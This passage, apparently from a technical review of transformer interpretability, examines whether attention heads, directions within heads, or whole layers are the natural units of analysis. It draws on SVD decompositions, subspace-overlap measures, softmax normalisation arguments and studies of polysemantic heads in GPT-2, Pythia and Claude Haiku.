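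The size of a query coordinate is not meaningful by itself, since we can shrink a plane in the queries and enlarge it in the keys to compensate. The product of the two lengths stays the same, so if a plane has large values in both the queries and the keys, the product remains large under any permitted change of coordinates.

Jin and colleagues also found that the large values matter more for using information from the current text than for recalling facts stored in the weights. When they rounded the model's numbers to save memory and ignored the large values, performance fell sharply on tasks that depend on understanding the text. This shows that the affected coordinates are important, but they matter for so many tasks that they are unlikely to be a single computation.

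### Splitting a score into terms

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a way of dividing a head that relies on the learned weights instead of the position encoding. It writes the QK circuit as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_r u_r v_r^T, where r = d_head

The directions u_1, u_2, … are perpendicular to each other, and so are v_1, v_2, …. The singular values σ_k are never negative and run from largest to smallest. The score of position i on position j is then the sum of the terms

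σ_k (x_i · u_k)(x_j · v_k)

Each term pairs one direction at the attending position with one at the position it attends to, and is large when both are strongly present. The SVD is computed from the product W_QK, so the choice of M doesn't affect it.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) asked how many of the 64 terms in a GPT-2 small head account for a given score. They used 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They considered only cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token.

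To separate signal from noise, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. For example, if the terms are 12, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the rule discards the last four, which add to −1, and keeps 12 and 6. The rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, often just 2 or 3. These were not simply the terms with the largest singular values, so the result doesn't mean that the QK circuits have low rank. Scores were also sparse on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

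The low counts are less impressive than they look, because the rule itself produces some of the sparsity. If the 64 terms were random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and happened to add up to 8 (one standard deviation for such a sum), the rule would keep only about four or five of them.

The more convincing evidence is that heads used similar terms from prompt to prompt, and that these terms fit what was already known about the heads. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term. Another, which helps the model avoid repeating "John", consistently used about six. A head that detects repeated tokens used a broad range, as we would expect if it has to compare whole token identities.

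Franco and Crovella also tested whether these directions matter by removing from the residual stream the part of an earlier head's output that lay along a later head's signal directions. For almost all the connections they tested, removing this part weakened the model's preference for the correct name, and adding more of it strengthened that preference. The interventions typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%. So a few directions can carry much of what one head passes to another, at least on this task.

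Still, singular vectors may not be the right directions, because they have to be perpendicular and features in superposition are not. Franco and Crovella suggest that a head could respond to more features than it has dimensions, each represented by a combination of a few singular vectors. And if two singular values are equal, the SVD determines only the plane spanned by their vectors, not the individual vectors.

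RoPE, which GPT-2 doesn't use, adds a further difficulty because it makes a head's singular vectors change with the distance between tokens. A term that explains the score between neighbouring tokens may not exist in the same form for tokens a hundred positions apart.

### Subspaces that several heads share

If the important parts of a head are directions in the residual stream, other heads can use the same directions. In the best-known case, an induction head's keys must read from directions that a previous-token head writes to. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, the induction head attends to "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. It can find "B" because a previous-token head has already marked that position as following "A".

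Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two such subspaces overlap. They find the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those, and so on. For two m-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

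PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_m

The projection kernel of two m-dimensional subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and m if they are identical. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so the first principal angle between them is 0. If the second is 60 degrees, the projection kernel is cos² 0° + cos² 60° = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the expected value is 64²/768, or about 5.3, so a score has to be well above that to suggest a connection.

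The older composition score, from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, multiplies the two heads' circuits together and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the circuits. A few directions with large singular values can dominate the score. The projection kernel does not use singular values and weights every direction in a subspace equally.

In a two-layer model, the projection kernel was high for two pairs of heads, each made up of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of these two pairs and was noisier across the rest. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel's top-ranked pairs included more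 of the heads that earlier work had linked to the "Mary and John" task than the composition score's did.

Yao and colleagues approve of the projection kernel because it compares subspaces of the residual stream, which rotational freedom does not change. But the kernel treats each head's whole subspace as one object, so it improves comparisons between heads without providing a way to divide them. It also gives full weight to directions that the head barely uses.

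Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found a more specific shared subspace. They gave language models blocks of random tokens, repeated three times, and measured how well the models predicted the third copy. After filtering, they had an average of about seven induction heads per model. Shuffling the QK circuits among these heads changed the probability of the correct token only mildly, while replacing them with QK circuits from random other heads reduced it significantly.

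They then used SVD to find the directions that the induction heads' QK circuits had in common, and kept 50 of them in GPT-2. When they edited a quarter of the model's heads so that their QK circuits could use only the subspace these directions span, accuracy fell slightly. When they instead removed the subspace from the same heads, accuracy fell sharply. They found similar results in several larger models and on three other tasks, including one with prompts like the "Mary and John" example.

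For copying, then, whether a QK circuit reads from the shared subspace matters more than which induction head has it. This is good evidence that a subspace can be a meaningful unit, but the subspace isn't always smaller than a head. In GPT-2 it has 50 dimensions, and a head has 64. In the larger models, Song and colleagues used a twentieth of the residual stream's width, which for Llama 2 7B is about 205 of 4,096 dimensions, while each head has 128. The shuffling experiment also moved whole QK circuits between heads, so it doesn't show that a circuit can be divided into smaller units.

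### How large the pieces would have to be

Luger and colleagues guess that most attentional features may have a rank between 2 and 6, which would make them practical to study, since researchers have already interpreted features of about that rank. But they say some features may need nearly the full head dimension. Such features would be hard to visualise or reason about, even if researchers could isolate them.

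They suspect that sums of rank-one heads, each with its own softmax, can't approximate every real head well. A small example shows one reason. Suppose a head connects each pronoun to a noun that matches it in both number and gender. Each match adds 1.5 to the score, and each mismatch subtracts 1.5. The QK circuit has rank 2, with one term for number and one for gender. A text contains four nouns, one for each combination of number and gender. The table compares this head with the average of two rank-one heads, one for number and one for gender.

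| Noun | Score in the rank-two head | Attention in the rank-two head | Average attention of two rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both | 3 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Matches number only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Matches gender only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Matches neither | −3 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Sharpening the rank-one heads' attention doesn't help much. Two nouns match the pronoun in number, so the number head must divide its attention between them, and the gender head has the same problem. The correct noun can never get more than half of the two heads' average attention. A single rank-one head also fails, because it can only rank the nouns in one order or its reverse, and a different noun must come first for each of the four types of pronoun.

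The terms that Franco and Crovella found add up to the attention score, but the softmax then exponentiates their sum, so the effect of one term on the attention pattern depends on all the others. Two terms can work together, as number and gender do here, and treating each as a separate computation would miss this.

The head that detects repeated tokens is a good candidate for a high-rank feature. Its function is easy to describe, but it uses a broad range of singular vectors, so splitting it into rank-one pieces would replace one simple rule with dozens of less meaningful ones.

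The same can happen on the OV side. A head that copies whatever token it attends to has to write a different vector for each token, whereas a rank-one OV circuit can only write more or less of a single vector. Luger and colleagues note that several existing methods describe attention layers using features with rank-one OV circuits. These methods split copying across many features, although it might be better understood as one behaviour.

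### Whether smaller units replace the head

Rotational freedom rules out interpreting single coordinates, at least where position encoding or normalisation doesn't fix them. This doesn't count against the head as a unit, because M and N act inside one head at a time and don't change the boundaries between heads. Without RoPE or normalised queries and keys, the architecture marks no boundaries inside a head, so it privileges the head but nothing smaller.

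The case for smaller units therefore depends mostly on what models learn. It is strongest for heads with several unrelated behaviours, such as one Luger and colleagues found that measures line width and also links the parts of split words and years. If each behaviour uses its own few directions, describing the behaviours separately would be simpler and lose little. The case is weakest for heads that apply one rule to many different tokens, because their rank is high even though their behaviour is simple.

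Even where smaller units work well, they may not fit inside a single head. The subspace that Song and colleagues found serves several induction heads. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model's attention weights into rank-one pieces without regard to head boundaries, and the pieces typically spanned several heads. A researcher who starts by dividing heads into directions may end up with units that belong to the whole layer rather than to any one head.

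## The case for the whole layer: many heads as one operation

We can write an attention layer as a single matrix product in which the heads are only blocks of columns, so dividing the layer into those blocks might be just a habit. This is the main mathematical argument for treating the whole layer as the unit, and its strength depends on what happens to the softmaxes when we combine the heads.

### Two ways to write one layer

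The paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), defines the layer by concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one output matrix W_O. As we saw at the start, this equals a sum of separate heads, each with its own block of W_O:

[A^1 V^1, …, A^H V^H] W_O = A^1 V^1 W_O^1 + … + A^H V^H W_O^H

Suppose two heads of dimension one produce the results 2 and 5, and the rows of W_O are (1, 0) and (3, 1). Concatenating the results and multiplying by W_O gives (2, 5) W_O = (17, 5). Multiplying each result by its own row of W_O and adding the products gives 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (3, 1), which is also (17, 5).

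*Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes the usual software implementation of multi-head attention, which adds a dimension to the query, key and value arrays to number the heads and computes all the heads at once. The results are the same as computing each head separately, so the way software groups the arithmetic is not evidence that either the head or the layer is the privileged unit.

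A second rewriting joins the attention patterns too. For a text of n tokens, each pattern is an n × n matrix. Place the H patterns side by side to get one n × Hn matrix, and stack what each head would write from each token into a matrix with Hn rows:

output = [A^1, A^2, …, A^H] S, where S stacks X W_OV^1, X W_OV^2, …, X W_OV^H

The table shows the joined matrix for two heads and three tokens. The scores at position 2 are (2, 0) in head 1 and (0, 2) in head 2. At position 3 they are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

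| | Head 1, token 1 | Head 1, token 2 | Head 1, token 3 | Head 2, token 1 | Head 2, token 2 | Head 2, token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Each row gives the weights for adding up six vectors, three from each head. The next layer receives only the total.

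Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, use nearly the same form to study how a layer with random weights spreads its output over different directions. They need it because the behaviour of single heads does not determine the behaviour of their sum. If two heads each write a vector of length 1, the total can have any length from 0 to 2, depending on the angle between them. Some properties therefore belong to the layer rather than to any single head, but this is true of any sum and doesn't tell us how to divide the sum into parts.

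### What one shared softmax would change

We can even write the scores as those of one large head. With two heads, we join a position's queries into one long query, (q^1, q^2), and give each token two keys padded with zeros, (k^1, 0) and (0, k^2). The long query's dot product with the first key is head 1's score, and its dot product with the second is head 2's. In the same way, a layer of H heads is one head of dimension H × d_head attending to Hn keys, except that the softmax normalises each head's block of n columns separately.

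To see what the exception does, write each head's normaliser explicitly, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) does. At a given position, let s_j^h be head h's score for token j, and let Z_h be the softmax denominator:

Z_h = exp(s_1^h) + … + exp(s_n^h)

The head's weight on token j is exp(s_j^h)/Z_h. If one softmax covered all Hn columns, the weight would be

exp(s_j^h) / (Z_1 + … + Z_H) = [Z_h / (Z_1 + … + Z_H)] × [exp(s_j^h) / Z_h]

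The second factor is the old weight, so a shared softmax would leave each head's pattern intact and multiply its whole contribution by Z_h/ΣZ. At position 3 in the table, Z_1 is 9.39 and Z_2 is 4.72, which gives factors of 0.67 for head 1 and 0.33 for head 2. At position 2 both denominators are 8.39, and both factors are 0.5. Because the factors vary by position, no fixed change to the OV circuits could undo them.

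With a shared softmax, adding a constant to all of a head's scores would also affect the output, which it currently doesn't. If we add 1 to all of head 1's scores at position 3, its pattern stays the same, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. But Z_1 rises to 25.52, and with a shared softmax head 1's factor would rise from 0.67 to 0.84 while head 2's fell. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, point out that a bias added to a head's keys shifts all of a position's scores equally, so we can delete it without changing anything. With a shared softmax, the same bias would control the head's weight relative to the others.

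A single head over Hn keys is therefore a different architecture, in which the original heads compete with each other. The block form describes the real layer only if we keep the boundaries between blocks.

### Splitting, merging and remixing heads

The number of heads is a different matter, because the layer's function does not fix it. Take a head of dimension 4. Its OV circuit is the product of a value matrix with four columns and an output matrix with four rows, so it is a sum of four rank-one matrices, one for each column and its matching row:

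A X W_OV = A X v_1 o_1 + A X v_2 o_2 + A X v_3 o_3 + A X v_4 o_4

Each term is itself a head, with the original QK circuit, of rank up to 4, and a rank-one OV circuit. Together the four heads compute the same function as the original head on every text. They are wasteful, since each has its own copy of the query and key matrices. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, the original head has 12,288 weights and the four together have 30,720. The split is also not unique, because changing the value coordinates inside the original head produces four different rank-one pieces.

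We can also merge two heads that have the same QK circuit into one, because only the sum of their OV circuits matters. The merged head may need a larger value dimension, up to twice the original.

An attention layer's function determines its set of distinct QK circuits and the sum of the OV circuits attached to each, as Tran, Vo and colleagues show in a corollary to their theorem on softmax heads. The exceptions are QK circuits whose OV circuits sum to zero, which contribute nothing to the output. The function therefore also determines the minimum number of heads, if their value dimensions can be as large as needed.

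Heads with different QK circuits can still produce the same attention pattern on a particular text. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) observes that a head is linear when its pattern is held fixed. If two heads attend in the same way, then, only the sum of their OV circuits affects the output. This is always the case at the first position, because the first token can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1, so the whole layer acts on it as a single matrix, the sum of all the OV circuits. Something similar happens when several heads have nothing relevant to attend to and all put most of their weight on the same token.

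There is also an exact way to regroup heads whose patterns differ. For two heads,

A^1 X W_OV^1 + A^2 X W_OV^2 = ½(A^1 + A^2) X (W_OV^1 + W_OV^2) + ½(A^1 − A^2) X (W_OV^1 − W_OV^2)

One part of the right-hand side uses the average of the two patterns, and another uses half their difference. At position 3 in the table, the average is (0.50, 0.34, 0.16) and half the difference is (0.29, −0.23, −0.05). The identity holds for every text. With H heads, we could use any invertible mixture of the H patterns.

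This is consistent with the earlier result that the separate softmaxes prevent us from mixing scores across heads, because here the mixing happens after the softmaxes. However, the new parts are no longer heads. The difference pattern has some negative weights and sums to zero, so no softmax can produce it.

Whether this counts in favour of the layer depends on what we require of a unit. If a unit must compute its own attention weights from its own scores, the heads are the only candidates, apart from duplicates. If a unit may be any rule for combining tokens, the layer offers endless choices, and some may be simpler than the heads. For example, if both heads have the same OV circuit, the difference term vanishes, and the layer averages the two attention patterns and uses a single rule for what to move. It would be natural to call that one operation, although it takes two softmaxes to compute.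 The idea of an attentional feature spread over several heads relies on this possibility, and we can learn how often it occurs only by studying trained models.

### Architectures that move the boundary

In some attention layers, heads share more than a residual stream. Grouped-query attention makes generating text more efficient by having several heads share keys and values, and multi-query attention uses a single set of keys and values for the whole layer. The heads keep their own queries and softmaxes, so merging them would change the function. But all the heads in a group can only move information that passes through the same value matrix. A researcher could reasonably study the group to learn what information is available to move, but would still have to study each head to learn where it comes from. Latent attention compresses each token into one short vector from which every head builds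 its keys and values, so the whole layer reads them from one subspace.

Work by Hayase and Karakida suggests that this sharing matters less than it seems. They prove that when heads share keys and values, the distribution of the layer's output over directions stays the same in the limit of long texts and wide heads, provided the number and size of the heads do not change. Tying the keys to the values within each head does change it. The heads' independent queries keep their attention patterns statistically separate even when the keys are identical. The proof assumes random weights and perpendicular token vectors, so it applies to layers before training. Trained heads could still come to depend on one another.

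Heads can also share the parts from which they build their scores. In 2020, Cordonnier and colleagues proposed a layer whose heads draw on a common pool of direction pairs. Head h's score for position i attending to position j is

Σ_r m_r^h (x_i · a_r)(x_j · b_r)

In the shared layer, all heads use the same directions a_r and b_r, but each head has its own list of multipliers m^h. Suppose one head matches words on number and gender, and another matches them on number and person. Ordinary heads would need four pairs of directions, because each stores its own pair for number. The shared layer needs only three, for number, gender and person, with multipliers (1, 1, 0) for the first head and (1, 0, 1) for the second. With a pool of H × d_head pairs, the shared layer can reproduce any ordinary layer exactly by setting each head's multipliers to 1 for its own d_head pairs and 0 for the rest.

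They were motivated by an observation about BERT-base, an early language model with 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. Individual heads used most of their dimensions. But when they joined all the query matrices in a layer and multiplied the result by the joined key matrices, a third of the dimensions held almost all of the product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). They concluded that the heads work in the same subspaces.

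This evidence is weaker than it looks. The measured product is the sum of the layer's QK circuits, and circuits that have nothing in common can still cancel in a sum. Random weights would also produce much of the contrast between the joined product and a single head. For random matrices of the same shapes, the top third of the dimensions would hold about 87% of the energy in the joined product and only about half in a single head. The training experiments are more convincing. Sharing projections across heads made it possible to use query and key matrices four times smaller at the same accuracy, and a translation model trained from scratch needed 35% fewer parameters in its attention layers. Ordinary heads therefore seem to store a good deal of duplicate information for computing scores. However, each head in the shared layer still has its own softmax and its own values.

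*Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) lets heads mix more directly. A learned matrix combines the scores of different heads just before the softmax, and another combines their attention weights just after it. This sounds as if it dissolves the heads, but we can rewrite it as an ordinary layer with wider heads. If L holds the first set of mixing weights, the k-th softmax receives the scores of a head with the QK circuit

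L_k1 W_QK^1 + L_k2 W_QK^2 + … + L_kH W_QK^H

Mixing the patterns after the softmax has the same effect as giving each softmax a mixture of the OV circuits. So there is still one head per softmax, but its circuits can have rank up to H × d_head instead of d_head. The higher limit fits the design's purpose, which was to address the way a layer eventually gets worse as it is divided into more and smaller heads. The mixing improved predictions of masked words and results on language comprehension tasks.

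Differential attention changes the inside of a head. Each head computes two softmaxes and subtracts one pattern, times a learned factor λ, from the other:

(A^a − λ A^b) X W_OV = A^a X W_OV + A^b X (−λ W_OV)

Ignoring any normalisation of the head's output, the right-hand side is two ordinary heads whose OV circuits are multiples of each other. The designer calls this one head, but it is two by the theorem's standard because its two patterns come from different QK circuits. A "head" in a model's configuration file therefore isn't always the mathematical unit, which in all these designs contains a single softmax.

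### How the number of heads limits a layer

A defender of the head can reply that the block form just restates the head boundaries, since the block edges are exactly where each softmax starts and stops. The XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, shows that these edges are more than notation, because something is lost when they are removed.

Suppose a final token attends to two tokens, each 0 or 1, and a head's output is its total attention weight on 1s. Head 1 gives 1s a score of 3 and 0s a score of 0, so it outputs nearly 1 if either token is 1. Head 2 swaps these scores, so it outputs nearly 0 unless both tokens are 1. Subtracting head 2's output from head 1's gives XOR. The last column shows the same subtraction with one softmax over both heads.

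| Bits | Head 1 | Head 2 | Difference, separate softmaxes | Difference, shared softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

With separate softmaxes, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time. With a shared softmax, the mixed case lies halfway between the other two, so no single threshold can separate it from both.

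Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, turn this into a general limit. They consider n bits, where XOR asks whether the number of 1s is odd, and a layer of H heads whose summed output goes to a simple readout. The readout computes a polynomial of degree D from the coordinates of that output and reports its sign. They prove that the layer can compute XOR only if

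D × H ≥ n

For eight bits, a linear readout (D = 1) needs eight heads, and a quadratic one needs four. Making the heads wider or more precise doesn't help.

The proof depends on the softmax denominators. If t of the n bits are 1, a head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both change linearly with t. The common denominator of H such fractions is a product of H linear terms, so their sum is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most H. A readout of degree D raises this to at most DH. As t runs from 0 to n, XOR changes value n times, and a polynomial needs degree at least n to change sign n times.

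If the heads shared one softmax, all the fractions would have the same denominator, Z_1 + … + Z_H. Their sum would be a ratio of two linear functions regardless of the number of heads, and the bound would become D ≥ n. Duplicate heads don't raise the limit either, because heads with the same QK circuit have the same denominator. The limit rises with the number of different softmaxes, and the layer's function determines that number.

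Hsu and Xu also show that their bound is tight, and they prove a second result about finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list with linear classifiers. Two heads, one for each task, can do this with fairly small vectors, but a single head needs exponentially more dimensions or precision. This is because any way of assigning scores to the numbers contains a long run in which the scores rise with the number, or a long run in which they fall. In a rising run, the larger numbers outweigh the minimum, and in a falling run, the smaller numbers outweigh the maximum.

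These limits apply to a single layer with a restricted readout. Hsu and Xu acknowledge that one head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function if its vectors are large or precise enough. Real models have MLP layers and many attention layers, so a language model with few heads per layer might perform these tasks by other means.

Nor does a limit on the number of heads imply that each head does a recognisable job. Tran, Vo and colleagues gloss their theorem as saying, roughly, that each head "plays its own unique role", but the theorem guarantees only that the other heads can't reproduce its contribution. Hsu and Xu's method for building optimal layers shows how little that can mean. For three bits, their method allows three heads whose contributions, together with a constant, add up to

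−55 + 1320/(3 + t) − 2520/(3 + 2t) + 1368/(3 + 3t)

For t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this equals 1, −1, 1 and −1, which is XOR with the two answers written as 1 and −1. All three heads give more weight to 1s, with scores of ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, and each head's contribution shrinks in size as the number of 1s grows. None of them computes the XOR of two of the bits or any other obvious step towards the answer. The layer needs all three softmaxes, but a person would recognise the computation only in their sum.

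## Does one head do one thing?

Researchers have found many attention heads with a recognisable job, but when they check these heads on ordinary text, they often find that the heads do other things too. How often this happens depends on what counts as one job, and there is no agreed test for that yet.

### Heads with recognisable jobs

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are the best-known example. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers and counted a head as an induction head only if it could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Such a sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head can pass only by copying from the earlier occurrence.

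Models with at least two layers formed induction heads during a short period early in training, when they also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads seemed to eliminate almost all of this ability.

Luger and colleagues found a looser kind of induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model reads "gleam" in a poem, this head attends to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so literal copying can't explain this. The researchers decomposed the head's scores and outputs into features from a learned dictionary. The largest part of the attention score came from pairing an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. The two types of head differ only in their QK circuits, and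 both can be described as finding a matching place and copying what is there.

Heads that look redundant can also do different things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They measured how much attention each head gave to the token that would come next if the text repeated. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 in that case, but more than 0.7 when at least two tokens matched. The researchers then altered real text with longer matches so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave 0.43.

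In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for heads' functions using only the weights. They passed each token's embedding through a head's OV circuit and checked which output tokens the head promoted most. A head that promotes "Paris" for "France" and "Cairo" for "Egypt" maps countries to capitals. They tested 20 such relations and counted a head as implementing one if the right answer was among its top few tokens for at least 15% of the relation's pairs.

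In the language model Pythia 12B, removing the heads that scored highest on the country-to-capital relation, up to 150 of them, cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero. Removing random heads instead left it at 95%, and removing the capital heads barely affected other tasks. The effect was less specific for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger". Removing those heads also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%, so at least some of them probably have other functions.

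Heads in the same layer can also write very different things. *HydraHead* (2026) translated the output of each of the 16 heads in a mid-to-late layer of Qwen3-1.7B into next-token predictions, and the heads' top predictions included many different tokens. The heads in that layer are therefore not all near-copies of one another, but a single head could still do several jobs.

### How heads come to specialise

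All the heads in a layer start with random weights and follow the same learning rule, so something has to make them diverge. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse how this happens in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each text is a list of random noise vectors, one of which has a signal added to it. The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions, in proportions that vary from text to text. The layer has to output the vector that contains the signal. Each head scores every vector by its dot product with a single learned vector, then averages the vectors, weighted by the softmax of their scores. The layer averages the heads' outputs.

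Suppose there are two hidden directions, one always present with the same sign and one whose sign flips at random. All the heads first align with the constant direction, after a number of examples proportional to the vectors' dimension D. They split up after a number proportional to D log D, when some turn towards the positive side of the flipping direction and others towards the negative side. In simulations with D = 10,000, the first stage took about 1 unit of training time and the split came at about 10. With several varying directions, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the one that varies most. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the split becomes perfectly sharp as D grows, and relate this to the sudden appearance of new behaviours in real models.

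A specialised head adds noise when its signal is absent, because its attention weights must still add up to one. Suppose a text has five tokens and two heads respond to opposite signals. The relevant token scores 5 in the first head and −5 in the second, and the other four tokens score 0 in both. The first head gives the relevant token a weight of 0.97, and the second gives it 0.002. When the two heads are averaged, just over half of the layer's output comes from the four irrelevant tokens, and higher scores can never raise the relevant token's share above 0.5. Giving each head a fixed output weight doesn't solve this, because the second head becomes the useful one when the signal flips.

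Sagitova and colleagues show that a single softmax over all the heads, with a learned bias for each head, avoids the problem. In the example, it gives the relevant token 0.95 of the total, and this share approaches 1 as the scores grow. If there are finitely many possible signals and one head for each, a layer with this softmax can reach the lowest possible error.

The choice of softmax also affected what each head learned. Heads with separate softmaxes learned mixtures of the hidden directions, while heads with the shared softmax tended to learn single directions. With three directions and separate softmaxes, eight heads learned the eight possible combinations of signs. Likewise, in a task with images of handwritten digits, ordinary heads each mixed several digits, while heads with the shared softmax learned distinct digit patterns. In this setting, the separate softmaxes that make heads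 structurally privileged also make them less specialized.

Applying this directly to language models would be risky because the theory covers a single layer without an output matrix or a residual stream. In a real model, the value and output matrices can filter out some of the noise. Sagitova and colleagues also note that in a related theoretical model, where attention layers learn linear regression from examples in the text, redundant heads are harmless in the limit.

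### A head with three jobs

An early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is one of the clearest examples of a head with several jobs. Earlier work had found that this head helps measure the width of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one, and heads in the layer before it help by counting characters. When Luger and colleagues examined the head on ordinary text, they found two more jobs. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

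They then checked whether the head itself treats the three cases differently. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, in the keys and in the outputs.

The clusters are evidence that joining the parts of a year and joining the parts of a word are different jobs, because the head uses different queries, keys and outputs for the two. Someone could still argue that they are the same job, since both reunite something the tokeniser split. Luger and colleagues treat PCA only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions that vary most may have no effect on attention scores, and two behaviours could differ only in directions that the analysis leaves out.

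Even in this clean case, naming the head's behaviour was not enough to predict it. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed. "Joins the parts of a year" is a good summary of what the head does on most examples, but the actual rule is narrower, and it is unclear why.

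Heads with well-established labels can have the same problem. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, the head that best matches the previous-token label gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. They found that it also works with other heads to attend to punctuation, brackets and line breaks.

### Counting heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common such heads are by inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained one for each layer on the joined results of its 12 heads, just before the output matrix. Each dictionary direction d therefore has 768 numbers, made up of a slice of 64 for each head. They estimated head k's share of a feature by comparing the lengths of the slices:

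share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_12‖)

For each head, one study examined the ten features in which that head had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The study concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, do at least two different things.

They checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it copies digits in text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and also completes the random-looking endings of web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, removing head 10.2 hurt the model's predictions more than removing any other head in its layer. So the method can find real polysemanticity, but confirming it in one head is little evidence about the other 129.

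The requirement that all ten features be related is strict. Kissane and colleagues identify two heads as detecting repeated tokens, based on nine of ten features for one head and eight of ten for the other, so even these heads would fail it. They also judged only about 80% of randomly chosen features to be interpretable. If the features on each head's list were interpretable at the same rate, and independently of one another, all ten would be interpretable in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of heads. The result could then be close to 14 out of 144 even if every head had a single job.

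This is a rough calculation, and a head's top features may be easier to interpret than random ones. The researchers also often saw several recognisable themes in one head, which unreliable features alone wouldn't explain. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because a head's less prominent jobs might not appear among its top ten features. It supports the view that polysemantic heads are common in GPT-2 Small, but the 90% figure is not precise.

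Elhelo and Geva's newer counts use a different method. They sorted 20 relations into four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation) and, among heads that implement at least one relation, calculated the share that implement relations from more than one category. The share was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models, and 11% in two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

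These figures are much lower than 90%, but they measure something narrower. The method examines only the OV circuit and can find only the relations on its list. It doesn't count heads whose two jobs fall in the same category, or heads whose second job involves position or whole phrases. The count probably wouldn't include the line-width head.

It is also unclear whether heads become more or less polysemantic as models grow. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that polysemanticity appears to increase because larger models pack more functions into each head. Elhelo and Geva found roughly the opposite, but their fixed list of relations could explain this. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, while Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120. If a larger model spreads the same 20 relations over more heads, fewer heads will handle more than one of them, even if each head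 performs as many functions in total.

### One general job or many similar ones

It can be hard to tell whether a head does one thing or several, because some heads have behaviours that resemble one another. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test for induction and also do more abstract things. When a sentence is repeated in translation, one head attends from each word in the French or German version to the word that should come next in an earlier version. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It gives about 65% of its attention from the colon to the right places in earlier lines of the same type.

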